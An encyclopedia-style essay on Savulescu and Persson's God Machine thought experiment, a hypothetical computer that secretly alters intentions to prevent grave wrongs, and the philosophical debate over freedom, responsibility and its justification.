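# Savulescu and Persson's God Machine, a computer that prevents grave wrongdoing

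## What the God Machine is and why it was imagined

The God Machine is an imaginary computer that monitors every human mind and changes a person's intention just before they would commit murder, rape or some other grave wrong. It does not otherwise intervene, and the person does not notice the change. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson introduced it in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, a 2012 article in *The Monist*. They used it to argue that preventing grave harm can justify the loss of the freedom to do grave wrong. Vagena (2018), in *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*, translated the whole article into Greek with their consent.

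The article belongs to a debate about moral enhancement, which means making people better at judging what is right, or more strongly motivated to do it. Parents, schools and religions have always attempted this. Savulescu and Persson argue for adding moral bioenhancement, which uses biomedical means such as drugs, brain stimulation or genetic change. They introduced the God Machine fairly late in that debate, to answer one objection.

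### The case for moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu first made their case in 2008. For most of human existence, people lived in small, close-knit groups with tools that could affect only their immediate surroundings. Savulescu and Giannopoulou (2025) put the typical group at about 150 members in *To Be Human is to Be Better*, Savulescu's interview with the philosophy journal *Conatus*. Human moral psychology suited that life. Savulescu and Persson call this psychology myopic because it makes people care about those near them and about the near future.

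Technology then changed the conditions people lived in but left their psychology much as it was. People now live in societies of millions, and their actions can affect the whole planet and future generations. Climate change is one result. Another is nuclear and biological weapons, which terrorists could use, as could states in wars over dwindling resources. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that these risks are worse because it is easier to harm than to benefit. If they are right, making people cleverer or better equipped without making them morally better adds to the danger.

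Savulescu and Persson think new inventions alone will not get liberal democracies out of this predicament. Citizens would also have to extend their concern beyond their own circle, and traditional moral education is probably not enough to bring that about. They therefore think biomedical means of doing so deserve serious research.

The last step is the weakest. The poor record of moral education shows that the task is hard, but not that a drug would do better. The British bioethicist John Harris reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He argued that the only reliable methods of moral enhancement, now and for the foreseeable future, are upbringing, education and socialisation, together with technologies that improve thinking in general rather than specifically ethical capacities.

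Savulescu and Persson devote much of the 2012 article to evidence that biology can shift moral behaviour. In one experiment they cite, by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, an investor gave money to a partner, who received three times the sum and decided how much to give back. Investors who had taken the hormone oxytocin by nasal spray entrusted significantly more money than those who had taken a placebo. But when Carsten De Dreu and colleagues asked people about sacrificing one person to save several, those on oxytocin were readier to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own, while race made no significant difference to those on the placebo. Savulescu and Persson therefore accept that oxytocin alone would not cure racism or terrorism. They also cite a study in which the antidepressant citalopram led people to divide money more fairly. These findings concern average behaviour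 in games and hypothetical dilemmas, and fall far short of showing that a computer could edit a single intention.

Harris took the phrase "freedom to fall" from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. He objected that moral enhancement would remove this freedom by making it impossible to do wrong, and he held that the ability to do right is worthless without it.

Savulescu and Persson deny that ordinary moral enhancement takes away anyone's freedom. They imagine John, a mathematics professor at Oxford who walks past a beggar at his college gate every day and looks away. He starts taking a drug that helps him vividly imagine being somebody else. Now he notices her suffering, thinks about it, and gives her an apple because he has decided she would spend money unwisely. The drug has changed what John notices, but he still acts for his own reasons. This example would not reassure someone who fears that the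 technology will eventually make wrongdoing impossible. Savulescu and Persson therefore imagine a world in which at least the worst acts really are impossible, and ask what would be so bad about living there.

### The story

The thought experiment is set in 2050. Optogenetics, a technique that uses genetic changes to make nerve cells respond to light, took off in 2020, and scientists can now alter human embryos so that outside equipment can read and control individual neurons. The altered neurons contain tiny signalling devices. When a neuron fires, it gives off an electromagnetic signature, and invisible light of the same frequency can control the neuron. A worldwide network, which has replaced the mobile phone network, collects the signatures and sends them to "bioquantum" computers that are trillions of times faster and more intelligent than the best computer of the early 2000s.

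The most powerful of these computers is the God Machine, which teaches and develops itself. It came out of the Great Moral Project, which was completed in 2045. It monitors the thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions of every human being, and can change them within nanoseconds.

The God Machine's designers meant to leave people almost complete freedom. If a man thinks about killing an innocent person, the machine does nothing until he has formed the intention and will inevitably carry it out. The machine then changes his mind. He doesn't notice the intervention. It seems to him that he has come to feel revulsion against killing, which he credits to effective moral education. People in 2050 know that the machine exists and suspect that it intervenes, but nobody knows how often.

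The God Machine rarely intervenes. The Great Moral Project also enhanced people morally, by biomedical and other means, and by 2050 altruism and a sense of justice run so deep that hardly anyone chooses to do wrong. Murders of innocent people have stopped and the prisons have closed. People in this imagined society prefer this to the old arrangement, in which a murderer went to prison for life after the victim was dead.

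A few people value complete freedom so highly that they take extra classes in moral enhancement, with advanced cognitive behavioural therapy (a psychological treatment that works on habits of thought), to rid themselves of every bad intention and desire. The machine then has no reason to intervene, so Savulescu and Persson say these people stay completely free. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* questions the rationale for enrolling, and there is something odd about it. A woman who has trained away every murderous wish still could not commit a murder if the wish returned. Her training only ensures that the machine stays idle, and she can't confirm even that, because an intervention feels exactly like a change of heart.

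It is also unclear how the machine reads the mind of anyone much over thirty, because the signalling neurons are put into embryos and the technique became common only in 2020. After telling the story, Savulescu and Persson discuss people who choose to connect to the machine, children who could disconnect as adults, and criminals who would have to be connected against their will. This fits badly with a computer that already watches everyone. A machine that people may join or leave is a much milder proposal than a universal one, so an argument for the first may not support the second.

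### Which acts the machine prevents

Savulescu and Persson give two different accounts of when the machine acts. In the first, it ignores small lies and minor cheating, and intervenes only when someone is about to damage the interests of a sentient being (one that can feel) beyond a certain threshold. Shortly afterwards, they describe a dispute over whether cheating in exams and adultery should be prevented, which the machine settles by preventing only acts that would send a person to prison.

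Savulescu and Persson seem to treat the prison rule as a more precise version of the harm rule, but it is easy to find cases that fall under one and not the other.

The harm rule and the prison rule can give different results for tax fraud. Someone who hides a large income costs each of several million fellow citizens a trivial amount. No single sentient being suffers serious harm, so under the harm rule the machine does nothing, unless it adds small losses together, which nothing in the story suggests. Under the prison rule it intervenes, at least in large cases, because many countries imprison people for serious tax fraud.

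Adultery can wreck a spouse's life and may well hurt more than some assaults do. Whether the harm rule covers it depends on where the threshold lies, which Savulescu and Persson leave open. Under the prison rule, the answer varies by country, since adultery is a crime in only some of them. A worldwide machine would need one penal code, and Savulescu and Persson don't specify whose.

The two rules differ most over the slaughter of animals. Cattle and pigs are sentient, and death sets back their interests about as seriously as anything could, so the harm rule, taken literally, would close every slaughterhouse in the world. The prison rule would leave them open, because slaughter is legal almost everywhere. Savulescu and Persson probably did not intend to abolish meat, but the wording of the harm rule implies it.

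The prison rule also covers acts that are not gravely immoral, because governments imprison people for many other reasons, such as peaceful protest. Some of the offences it covers involve no wicked intention. A driver who carelessly kills a cyclist may go to prison, but he has no intention to kill for the machine to change, so a computer that worked only on intentions could not have emptied the prisons.

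Persson and Savulescu (2016) returned to the machine in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, while answering Harris's book *How to be Good*, and clarified some of these points. Their examples are now murder, torture and rape. The machine would not prevent petty larceny, and they count tax evasion among the lesser wrongs that people could still commit and learn from. This is much closer to the harm rule than to the prison rule, since tax evaders do go to prison. They also explain that the threshold has to be high because interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it. By that reasoning, the criminal code can't settle which acts the machine should prevent, and each kind of act needs its own comparison of harms. They add in a parenthesis that the machine might also stop people from doing such things unintentionally, which would cover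 the careless driver, but they don't explain how it would do this. The acts they would prohibit irrevocably include killing and torturing innocent people, but they don't mention slaughtering animals, so it remains unclear whether the machine would prevent that.

The two versions also differ in when the machine acts. In the 2012 version, it acts after a person has formed an intention. Savulescu and Persson note in a footnote that people therefore stay free to choose to fall, though they cannot act on the choice. In the 2016 version, the machine may act "as soon as it registers that someone is about to decide", or immediately after the decision, and the person may forget about the whole thing. Acting before the decision takes away the choice as well as the deed. Both versions require some prediction, since people with firm intentions sometimes back out, but acting earlier requires more because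 the machine has to predict the decision itself.

### What the authors claim for it

Savulescu and Persson do not regard the machine as moral enhancement. John's drug made him more responsive to another person's suffering, whereas the machine replaces a would-be killer's intention without making him more responsive to anything. In their conclusion, they describe such control as subjecting a person to an alien will. Pastwa (2025), who interprets the story in *The God Machine* as technology taking over the role of religion, does call the machine a form of moral enhancement. The distinction matters because an objection that succeeds against the machine may not apply to a drug like John's.

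The machine would also do little about the problem that started the debate in 2008. It would stop a terrorist with a biological weapon, but climate change comes from an enormous number of ordinary acts, and the machine would allow nearly all of them because they cross neither threshold. Savulescu and Persson use the machine for a narrower purpose. They want to isolate the value of being free to do grave wrong and weigh it against the harm alone.

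It is not entirely clear how seriously Savulescu and Persson mean the God Machine as a proposal. In 2012 they asked why people should not build one as a safety net for cases where moral enhancement had not worked well enough. By 2016 they said that it was unlikely to become real in the foreseeable future, if ever, and that the point was to find out whether anything rational lies behind "the negative gut reaction most of us are prone to have". They observe that most people approve when the police foresee a terrorist attack and prevent it, and that the machine does the same thing more effectively. Anyone who welcomes the police work but recoils from the machine ought to be able to name the difference. There may well be one, since the police do not directly alter the terrorist's mind, but the critic has to explain why it matters so much.

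In the 2025 interview Savulescu again called the machine a thought experiment, this time one "meant to test the idea that we must always prioritize freedom". But he also discussed using such a machine to prevent the sexual abuse of children, saying that "if we had a God machine, we should consider employing it". He imagined an ankle bracelet that detects when an adult is about to have sex with a minor and immobilises the adult until the police arrive or the child is safe. He thought people should embrace such a device, or at least explore and test it, but he would not want it used on people going to a protest about immigration. The bracelet is much less radical than the machine of 2012 because it restrains the body without altering the mind.

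Savulescu was more cautious about using God Machines in practice than about the idea in principle. The 2012 story describes no mistakes by the machine, but he said real ones would be imperfect, just as courts are when they jail or execute innocent people. He also said that misapplying the technology could deprive people of an enormous amount of freedom.

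## Whether people under the machine are free and responsible

The God Machine might take away a person's freedom to form a bad intention, or only the freedom to act on it. It might also take away responsibility for acting well, so that a peaceful citizen of 2050 would deserve no credit for never having killed anyone. A person could lose the freedom without losing the responsibility, or the reverse. The 2012 machine takes away only the freedom to act, and the 2016 machine may also take away the freedom to choose, but it is unclear in both versions whether a man deserves credit for rejecting a murder he considered.

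### The freedom to fall

Harris takes his phrase from lines in Milton where God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris reads this to mean that God could have made falling impossible, but only by taking away people's freedom. He then distinguishes knowing what is good from doing it, since someone who knows the right thing to do still has to choose it. He thinks nobody can choose it unless they could also choose wrongly, and that "there is no virtue in doing what you must".

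Harris quotes William Golding's novel *Free Fall* to convey what this freedom feels like. The narrator remembers sitting by a fountain in a park as a small boy and realising he could take any of the paths leading away from it. The example doesn't quite fit the argument, because none of the boy's paths led to anything wicked, so the God Machine would have let him take any of them. Harris needs to show that removing one terrible option spoils the choice among the rest.

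Harris also doesn't make clear which freedom he means. Pugh (2017) points out in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that Harris sometimes defends the freedom to do wrong and sometimes the freedom to choose it. Pugh explains the difference with Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which a violent young man called Alex undergoes aversion therapy, the Ludovico technique. Afterwards he feels sick whenever he starts to form a violent intention, and can't carry it out. On Pugh's analysis, Alex has lost freedom of action but kept freedom of choice. A revised technique that changed his emotions so that he never decided on violence would take away his freedom of choice.

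The God Machine of 2012 falls awkwardly between these techniques. It lets a man choose murder but then removes the choice from his mind. Unlike Alex, who at least knows what is stopping him, the man believes he made the change himself.

### Frankfurt's case

Harris's argument seems to rely on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that a person is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt published a counterexample to this principle in 1969, which Persson and Savulescu adapted in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*.

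In an example of their version, a nurse learns that an elderly patient has left her money in his will. She considers giving him an overdose, reflects that he trusts her and wants to live, and decides to look after him properly. Unknown to her, her brain contains a "freaky mechanism" that would have irresistibly made her decide to look after him if she had been about to decide on the overdose. So she could not have decided on the overdose.

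But the mechanism never did anything. The nurse decided by thinking about her patient, as a nurse with an ordinary brain might have done, and the ordinary nurse clearly deserves praise. Persson and Savulescu conclude that the nurse with the mechanism deserves it too. In their view, responsibility depends on what actually led to the decision, not on what would have happened if she had started to decide differently. If they are right, the principle of alternative possibilities is false.

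The God Machine would put everyone in the nurse's position, at least for the gravest wrongs. The same reasoning implies that people the machine leaves alone still deserve credit for what they do. The main complication is that people in 2050 know about the machine, while the nurse knows nothing about her mechanism. Pugh cites Aristotle's view that people make choices about what they believe to be in their power. A nurse who knew that the machine would stop her might never seriously consider the overdose, and it is less obvious what we would be praising her for. Still, she could know about the machine and have good motives, just as a man who walks past a heavily guarded jeweller's every morning may simply have no wish to rob it.

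### Freedoms that people never use

Harris thought this missed the point. Pugh quotes his answer from *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014): "The issue is not praiseworthiness; it is liberty." In his book *How to be Good*, Harris compared someone with the mechanism to a person who doesn't know she is in a locked room, and who isn't free to leave whether or not she wants to.

Persson and Savulescu agree that the woman in the locked room isn't free to leave, but they think she can still stay freely. Since she doesn't know about the lock, it plays no part in her thinking. She could deliberate in exactly the same way in an unlocked room, so they see no reason to call her decision, or her staying, any less free. In their second version, she has no idea whether the door is locked and could get up and check, but she doesn't because she wants to stay anyway. They find it peculiar to suppose that whether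 she stays freely depends on a fact she has freely chosen not to find out.

In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) replied that the locked room comes from John Locke, who imagined a man happily talking to a companion in a room he can't leave. Locke held that the man stays voluntarily but "has not freedom to be gone". The two sides now agree about almost everything in the example. Persson and Savulescu need to show only that the woman stays freely, because they are arguing about responsibility, while Harris is arguing about liberty and needs to show only that she can't get out.

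Harris then gave examples of people who lose freedoms they never try to use. In one, officials secretly cancel your passport. You never travel, so you never find out, but you were proud of the passport, and the reassurance it gave you was an illusion. In another, a seriously ill woman hoards painkillers so that she can end her life if it becomes unbearable, and the God Machine replaces them with sugar pills. She dies naturally without taking any. In a third, the machine erases Harris's knowledge of Italian while he sleeps. He thinks it absurd to say that this does him no harm unless he later tries to speak the language and fails.

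These examples show that people can lose something valuable without noticing, but they don't refute Frankfurt's case, because the ill woman can be fully responsible for how she spends her last months even though the pills are useless. Harris also accuses Persson and Savulescu of thinking that people have a capacity only while they use it. But Persson and Savulescu say plainly that the person with the mechanism is not free to choose wrongly, even though she never tries to.

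The examples are also limited because travelling, speaking Italian and controlling the end of one's life are all things that a decent person might have good reason to want. A case closer to the God Machine is that of a man who keeps a bottle of poison in case he ever decides to kill his neighbours. Someone secretly replaces the poison with water, and he never opens the bottle. It is hard to believe that he has lost much.

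Pugh finds a stronger argument in Harris, and this one does concern responsibility. Harris thinks of agents as people whose decisions make a difference in the world. Under the God Machine, the nurse's patient survives her temptation whatever she decides, so his survival does not depend on her as it would in an ordinary hospital. Pugh connects this with Aristotle's view that people must exercise their virtues, as well as possess them, to flourish. On this reading, the machine threatens everyone's chance of flourishing, even that of people who never want to do wrong.

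Pugh doesn't think the argument succeeds. The nurse still controls whether the patient lives because of her decision or the machine's, and that may be all the control responsibility requires. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require even less, only that her act come from her own capacity to respond to reasons. Pugh also observes that people need friends, health and other external goods to flourish, and that violent people can take these away, so preventing grave wrongs may protect flourishing. Because the machine would ignore everyday conduct, the nurse would still decide how kindly to treat the patient and whether to steal from his wallet.

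### "Ought implies can"

Harris had another argument against following Frankfurt. He claimed that anyone who gives up the principle of alternative possibilities must also give up "ought implies can", the widely held principle that a person ought to do something only if they can do it. That would be a high price, since it seems absurd to tell someone who can't swim that they ought to have swum out to a drowning child. Persson and Savulescu set out his argument from *How to be Good*, which runs roughly as follows:

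1. "Ought implies can" is incompatible with determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens.
2. Indeterminism implies the principle of alternative possibilities.
3. Therefore, denying the principle of alternative possibilities also involves denying "ought implies can".

Persson and Savulescu think the argument needs repair to be valid. Determinism is either true or false, so if "ought implies can" is incompatible with determinism, it implies indeterminism. By premise 2, indeterminism implies the principle of alternative possibilities. "Ought implies can" therefore implies that principle, and if the principle is false, so is "ought implies can".

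They then object to premise 1, which expresses incompatibilism, here the view that there can be no moral obligations in a deterministic world. Yet earlier in the same book Harris wrote that "some version of compatibilism is probably right". A compatibilist can say that a person is able to leave a room when she would leave if she decided to. People can do many things in this sense even if determinism is true, so premise 1 is false on that reading.

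Harris had already conceded, in a note to *How Narrow the Strait!*, that his argument begs the question between compatibilists and incompatibilists. Premise 2 also looks doubtful. Even if some atoms decay at random, that doesn't let the nurse bypass the mechanism in her head, and it doesn't show that she must be able to bypass it to be responsible.

Persson and Savulescu also have a more direct answer, which doesn't depend on determinism. They never claimed that anyone ought to do something impossible. The nurse ought to look after her patient, and she can. They deny only that she must also be able to neglect the patient in order to have this obligation.

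### The person whose mind the machine changes

Frankfurt's case works because the mechanism never intervenes. If the nurse were instead about to choose the overdose and the mechanism intervened, she would look after her patient only because the mechanism made her decide to. The mechanism would then be part of what actually led to her decision, so by Persson and Savulescu's own standard she would deserve no praise for it.

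They accept that she is not free either. The mechanism, they write, "deprives you of your freedom – and even ability" to decide on wrongdoing and carry it out. They likewise say that people under the God Machine would not be free to commit gravely immoral acts intentionally. *Enharrisment* (Persson and Savulescu 2016), a further reply to Harris, counts the machine among the interventions that undermine freedom. Frankfurt's case therefore helps them defend the machine's effect on innocent people, but they need another argument to justify what the machine does to the would-be murderer.

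Whether a would-be murderer deserves blame probably depends on when the machine acts. In the 2012 version, he forms the intention himself before the machine acts, so he is rather like a man whose gun jams. He harms nobody, but we can blame him for meaning to. If the machine acts before he decides, he has only been thinking about murder, and it seems unfair to blame him for a decision he never made, even if the machine predicted it correctly.

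### Young's objections

In *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* (2020), the philosopher Garry Young questions whether the machine's intervention makes sense under established views of how beliefs, desires and intentions produce action. Intentions normally come from desires and beliefs. If a man wants his brother's inheritance and believes that killing him is the only way to get it, that desire and belief explain why he intends to kill him. If the machine deletes only the intention, he now intends to spare his brother, but nothing in his mind explains why, and the old desire and belief could produce the intention to kill again a minute later.

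Savulescu and Persson's story partly avoids this problem, because the man comes to feel revulsion against killing, which explains his change of mind. But the machine has then altered his feelings as well as his intention, and making the intervention more intelligible requires it to change more of his mind.

Young also considers the victim. Someone facing an attacker in 2050 would know that the machine would stop him, and so might have no reason to be afraid, or might feel only the fear people feel on a rollercoaster. The victim would still learn that the attacker had wanted to kill him, which would change their relationship. Young suggests that it may be better for the machine to intervene early enough to prevent the confrontation. That would spare the victim, but it could also take away more of the attacker's choice.

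Young's objection about praise is harder to answer. He argues that people under the machine seem unable to give warranted praise to anyone, themselves included, for refraining from a gravely immoral act. He thinks such restraint ordinarily deserves praise because the person knows they could have done the deed, and people in 2050 know that they couldn't. Frankfurt's case gives a reason to think the praise may still be deserved, but people can't tell when it is, since nobody notices an intervention.

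In the 2012 version, the doubt wouldn't affect everyone equally. The machine intervenes only after a person has formed an intention, so a woman who has never come close to wanting anyone dead can be fairly confident that her restraint is her own. A man who nearly killed his brother and then drew back can't be, although his restraint might have been the most admirable. In the 2016 version, the person may forget the whole episode, so even the woman can't be sure.

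Young also warns of a slippery slope. His working definition of gross immorality is whatever most members of a society agree is grossly immoral. If the machine used that definition, its list of forbidden acts would grow whenever most people came to see another act as grossly immoral. Persson and Savulescu's high threshold offers some protection, but people who disagreed about how bad an act was would also disagree about where the list should stop.

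Young doubts that the extra classes make sense for the people who take them, whom he calls Freedom Lovers. He also thinks that Savulescu and Persson's idea of "complete freedom" is too stringent. If people are completely free as long as the machine never intervenes, most people in 2050 already have complete freedom, and the classes would at most protect them from a future intervention.

### What moral freedom is worth

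Even a real freedom can have little value. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia, who warns that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom". He thinks moral behaviour is extremely important no matter how free it is. Persson and Savulescu turn to Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who describes parents abusing their little daughter and asks why anyone should have to know good and evil "when it costs so much".

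The philosopher Michael Hauskeller disagrees, basing his case on what he calls the "Little Alex" problem, after Burgess's Alex. Many readers feel that something has gone badly wrong when the treatment stops Alex from hurting people, even though that ought to be an improvement. In *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?*, Hauskeller (2017) admits that this feeling is hard to defend, because a world without moral evil hardly seems worse than one in which people are free to do evil and actually do it. Anyone who prefers the world with evil seems to be saying that the bad can sometimes be better than the good, and Hauskeller defends that view.

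According to Pugh, Hauskeller is troubled that other people engineer Alex's thoughts and feelings and so gain control over him. Drawing on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Hauskeller fears that people who got used to this would stop seeing one another as free and equal beings guided by reasons, and would become means to the end of morality. Robert Sparrow goes further in *Better Living Through Chemistry* (2014), arguing that the power to control people in this way can make them unfree even if nobody uses it.

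This explains, better than Harris does, why freedom might matter more than preventing serious harm. It also depends on a prediction about how people would come to see themselves. A society that knew about the God Machine might well lose respect for its members' choices, but it might also go on much as before, since the machine would leave nearly all of those choices alone.

John Danaher, who teaches law at the University of Galway, thinks Hauskeller misunderstands the kind of value moral freedom has. In a 2016 blog post, *Moral enhancement and moral freedom*, he noted that the freedom-to-fall objection closely resembles religious believers' explanations of why God permits evil. Both require the freedom to do evil to be valuable enough to make up for the evil people do with it. In *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2018), Danaher argues that this freedom is probably not good in itself.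 He calls it an "axiological catalyst", meaning that it makes good deeds better and bad deeds worse.

Pulling a stranger out of a river seems better when the rescuer acts freely than when she acts under hypnosis. Most people would say that torture, by contrast, is worse when the torturer acts freely. If freedom were good in itself, his freedom would be something good to set against the victim's pain. Danaher's view therefore seems rather favourable to the God Machine, which would remove freedom only where it makes things worse and would leave people free to rescue strangers. Danaher also argues that moral enhancement may not undermine moral freedom in the first place, but that argument can't be applied to the machine, given what Persson and Savulescu concede about it.

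Pugh thinks critics have spent too much effort on whether the God Machine is compatible with freedom, because people's answers mostly reflect their existing beliefs about free will. He would rather question them about existing practices. For example, a US naval correctional unit for a time painted holding cells Baker-Miller pink after studies suggested that seeing the colour made people less aggressive, and violent confrontations fell. The colour affects prisoners' emotions without giving them any reasons. Pugh applies the philosopher Neil Levy's "parity principle", under which we should judge an intervention by its costs and benefits, regardless of whether it works through the brain or through the surroundings.

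If the freedom that critics defend has only modest value, preventing serious harm will outweigh it. If it is so valuable that nobody may ever violate it, then painting prison cells pink was also a grave wrong, which is hard to believe. Pugh allows that a critic might avoid this dilemma by finding a morally important difference between the two interventions. For example, people may have more control over influences they can perceive, and prisoners can see the pink walls, while nobody can perceive the God Machine at work.

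A critic could also reply that freedom of choice matters far more than freedom of action, and so support the police but still oppose the God Machine. According to Pugh, the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz holds roughly this view. Bublitz thinks we ought to stop a man from committing a murder even though this restricts his freedom to do evil, but he objects strongly to interfering with the choice itself. Harris can't make this reply, because he thinks freedom of choice is worth having only together with the freedom to act on it. Prison takes away freedom of action too, so Harris would still have to explain why it is acceptable to lock up a dangerous man but not to change his mind.

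## Whether preventing grave harm justifies the machine, and who would control it

Savulescu and Persson concede that the God Machine takes away a freedom, so they need to show that the loss is worth bearing. Their argument for this in 2012 takes up only a page or so. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Freedom is one value among several, and other values can outweigh it.
2. The machine takes away only the freedom to do grave wrong.
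3. The people it saves gain far more than the would-be offenders lose.
4. Society may use force to stop people from harming others.
5. Changing an offender's mind is milder than sending him to prison.
6. So society may use the machine, even on people who don't want it.

### Weighing freedom against the victims

Harris doubts that much can outweigh freedom. Savulescu, Douglas and Persson quote him in *Autonomy and the Ethics of Biological Behaviour Modification*, a reworking of the 2012 article, as calling freedom "certainly as precious, perhaps more precious than life". A man may well value his own freedom above his own life, and people have died for theirs. But a murderer would be putting his freedom above somebody else's life, and it is hard to see what would entitle him to do that.

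Harris wrote that the machine was "a million times worse than Milton's God", and that he did not for a moment think everyone would be better off without evil. Persson and Savulescu reply with Ivan Karamazov's story of the abused girl. They argue that Milton's God permits a child's torture for the sake of her torturers' freedom, though she gains nothing from it. Harris also complained that nobody under the machine could learn from moral mistakes. They answer that some wrongs do too much harm to be justified by what the wrongdoer might learn.

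Ivan is an awkward ally, though, because in the next chapter of the novel he imagines an old inquisitor who has taken away people's freedom to make them happy, and few readers take the inquisitor as a model. The inquisitor takes away far more freedom than the machine would, but he is just as sure as its designers would be about which freedoms people are better off without.

The 2012 article, as quoted in the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, concludes that sparing everyone from serious crime would make up for any loss. This is convincing if we compare one murderer with one victim, but the machine takes the same freedom from billions of people who would never have killed anyone. The review also cites Bronstein, a critic who asks whether moral perfection is worth losing autonomy "on a large scale". The worry about scale is fair, although the machine doesn't aim at perfection.

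The story makes it harder to judge whether the machine is justified. By 2050, moral enhancement has made people so good that the machine hardly ever intervenes. This helps show how little it interferes with anyone, but it also means it prevents very few murders. It would do far more good in a society like today's, but there it would have to change many more minds. A machine that rarely acts could still be worth having if one of the rare offenders would have killed thousands. Otherwise, the argument depends on innocent people losing almost nothing, and Sparrow thinks they lose a great deal.

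### What the harm principle permits

To justify the use of force, Savulescu and Persson cite John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1859 that society may exercise power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that his own good is not a sufficient reason. In Vagena's translation, they call it indisputable that human well-being and respect for basic rights outweigh autonomy here. They then ask whether any way of preventing harm could be more moral than getting someone to change his mind.

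Mill's harm principle isn't enough to justify the God Machine, because it covers when society may interfere with people but not which methods it may use. Mill also counted the "inward domain of consciousness", which includes thought and feeling, as belonging to the individual. A would-be murderer's intention is no longer private once he is about to act on it, and Mill accepted that governments may prevent crimes as well as punish them. But he was thinking of laws, penalties and public disapproval, which people know about. A man who resents a law can argue against it, or break it and defend himself in court, but he can't contest what the machine does to him, because he doesn't know it has happened.

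Sparrow draws on Habermas to explain why this matters, comparing teaching with manipulation. A teacher who tells a child that stealing is wrong has to be able to offer reasons the child should accept, and the child could in principle reply with a better argument. Someone who alters a brain only has to ask whether the method works. *Better living through chemistry* treats this as a difference in how people relate to one another, which would remain even if both methods left the brain in the same state.

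This can't be an objection to every use of force, since police who wrestle a gunman to the ground don't offer him reasons either. But they leave him with his own opinion of what happened, which he can tell a lawyer.

The machine is kinder to the offender than prison is, because he keeps his home and job and has no murder on his conscience. Many people serving life sentences would presumably have chosen the machine in advance. But a court imprisons only people it has convicted, after a hearing where they can contest the charges, while the machine reads everybody's mind. Prison also leaves the offender free to believe that his sentence is unjust.

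Persson and Savulescu admit that the machine goes further than the law. People can break a law and risk punishment, but the machine removes their ability to commit the act. They think the horror of the acts justifies this. That is plausible for the torture of a child, but it assumes that the machine prevents the right acts. If a law is unjust, people may have good reason to break it, and the machine could make that impossible.

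### Connecting by choice

Consent would remove some of these difficulties. Savulescu and Persson argue in their 2012 article that the machine need not undermine the autonomy of a person who connects to it voluntarily, because she is making a precommitment, as Ulysses did. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he plugged his crew's ears with wax and told them to tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he begged for release. When he begged, they tightened the ropes, respecting the decision he had made when he could think clearly.

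Savulescu and colleagues add that the case for autonomy is clearest when the machine also blocks an irrational desire. They call Ulysses's desire irrational because the song filled his attention and kept him from vividly imagining the alternatives. A man in a jealous rage may be in a similar state. But a man who has spent months planning to poison his aunt for her money may have imagined the alternatives vividly and still prefer the money, so his plan, though wicked, isn't obviously irrational.

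Even a sincere precommitment may stop binding a person. *Binding the Self* (2023) argues that a precommitment binds someone only if her earlier wishes express the values she still holds better than her current wishes do. The jealous man would probably pass this test, because he still loves his wife and will be appalled tomorrow. But suppose a woman connects to the machine at twenty and by forty has come to believe sincerely in political violence. Her values have changed, so her earlier agreement no longer expresses them. We may still want to stop her, but we can't claim that doing so respects her autonomy.

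Sparrow accepts that people may bind themselves, within limits. At worst, he thinks, an earlier self tyrannises a later one. He points out that binding oneself needs no advanced neuroscience, since Ulysses could have done it by drinking too much wine to stand up.

A voluntary machine would miss many of the people it is for. If adults may disconnect whenever they like, the most dangerous will do so, or will never join. If adults may not disconnect, the machine will control people who object to it, and consent will no longer justify what it does to them. A thirty-day notice period would help a little, because it would give the jealous man time to calm down, but the poisoner could wait it out. The machine might catch the poisoner earlier, since he would still be connected when he decided to leave in order to kill, but then he would never really have been free to leave.

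Savulescu and Persson do not think connecting children to the machine would clearly be wrong. Adults would physically restrain a child who was about to kill someone, and moral education already shapes what children want. The machine would remove only the worst desires, and it would spare the child prison and the stigma of a terrible crime. The child could choose as an adult whether to stay connected.

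Because nobody notices an intervention, an eighteen-year-old making that choice would have to decide whether she needed the machine without knowing whether it had ever changed her mind.

Savulescu and Persson suggest that if anything about the machine is wrong, it is forcing adults to connect. But criminals are unlikely to volunteer, so society would have to connect some people against their will. Savulescu and Persson expect this group to be small if moral enhancement is widespread. It is unclear how society would choose these people. Connecting only convicted offenders would not prevent murders by people with no convictions. To prevent those murders, society would have to connect people who had done nothing wrong, and the only justification for connecting them would again be preventing harm.

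In their chapter with Thomas Douglas, Savulescu and Persson tell a version of the story in which consent hardly features. By 2100, governments implant a phone called the iPhone 10EEE in every newborn so that people can communicate by thought. A government spin-off company then learns to detect and change gravely immoral intentions by hacking into the network, and the government adopts the technique, although people had accepted the device as a phone.

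### Sparrow's kind master

Sparrow's main objection would apply even if the machine never made a mistake. It relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not anyone uses that power. Pettit imagines a kind master who could thwart any of his slave's plans but for now lets the slave live as he pleases. Most people feel that the slave still isn't free, because he depends on the master's goodwill.

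Sparrow thinks everyone under the God Machine is in the slave's position. The machine changes only gravely immoral intentions, but the same techniques could change any others. So even a woman who has never wanted to hurt anyone is subject to its power. Sparrow concludes that by taking away the freedom to fall, the machine takes away people's freedom altogether. If he is right, the extra classes in the 2012 story do not make anyone free, since a slave who trains himself to want only what his master allows is still a slave.

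Harris had also compared the machine to selling or giving oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu reply that the machine restricts freedom only slightly. They compare it to a social contract, under which the laws of a decent state restrict people's freedom without enslaving them. This reply works much better against Harris than against Sparrow. Pettit's slave suffers no interference at all, so pointing out how rarely the machine interferes doesn't answer Sparrow's objection.

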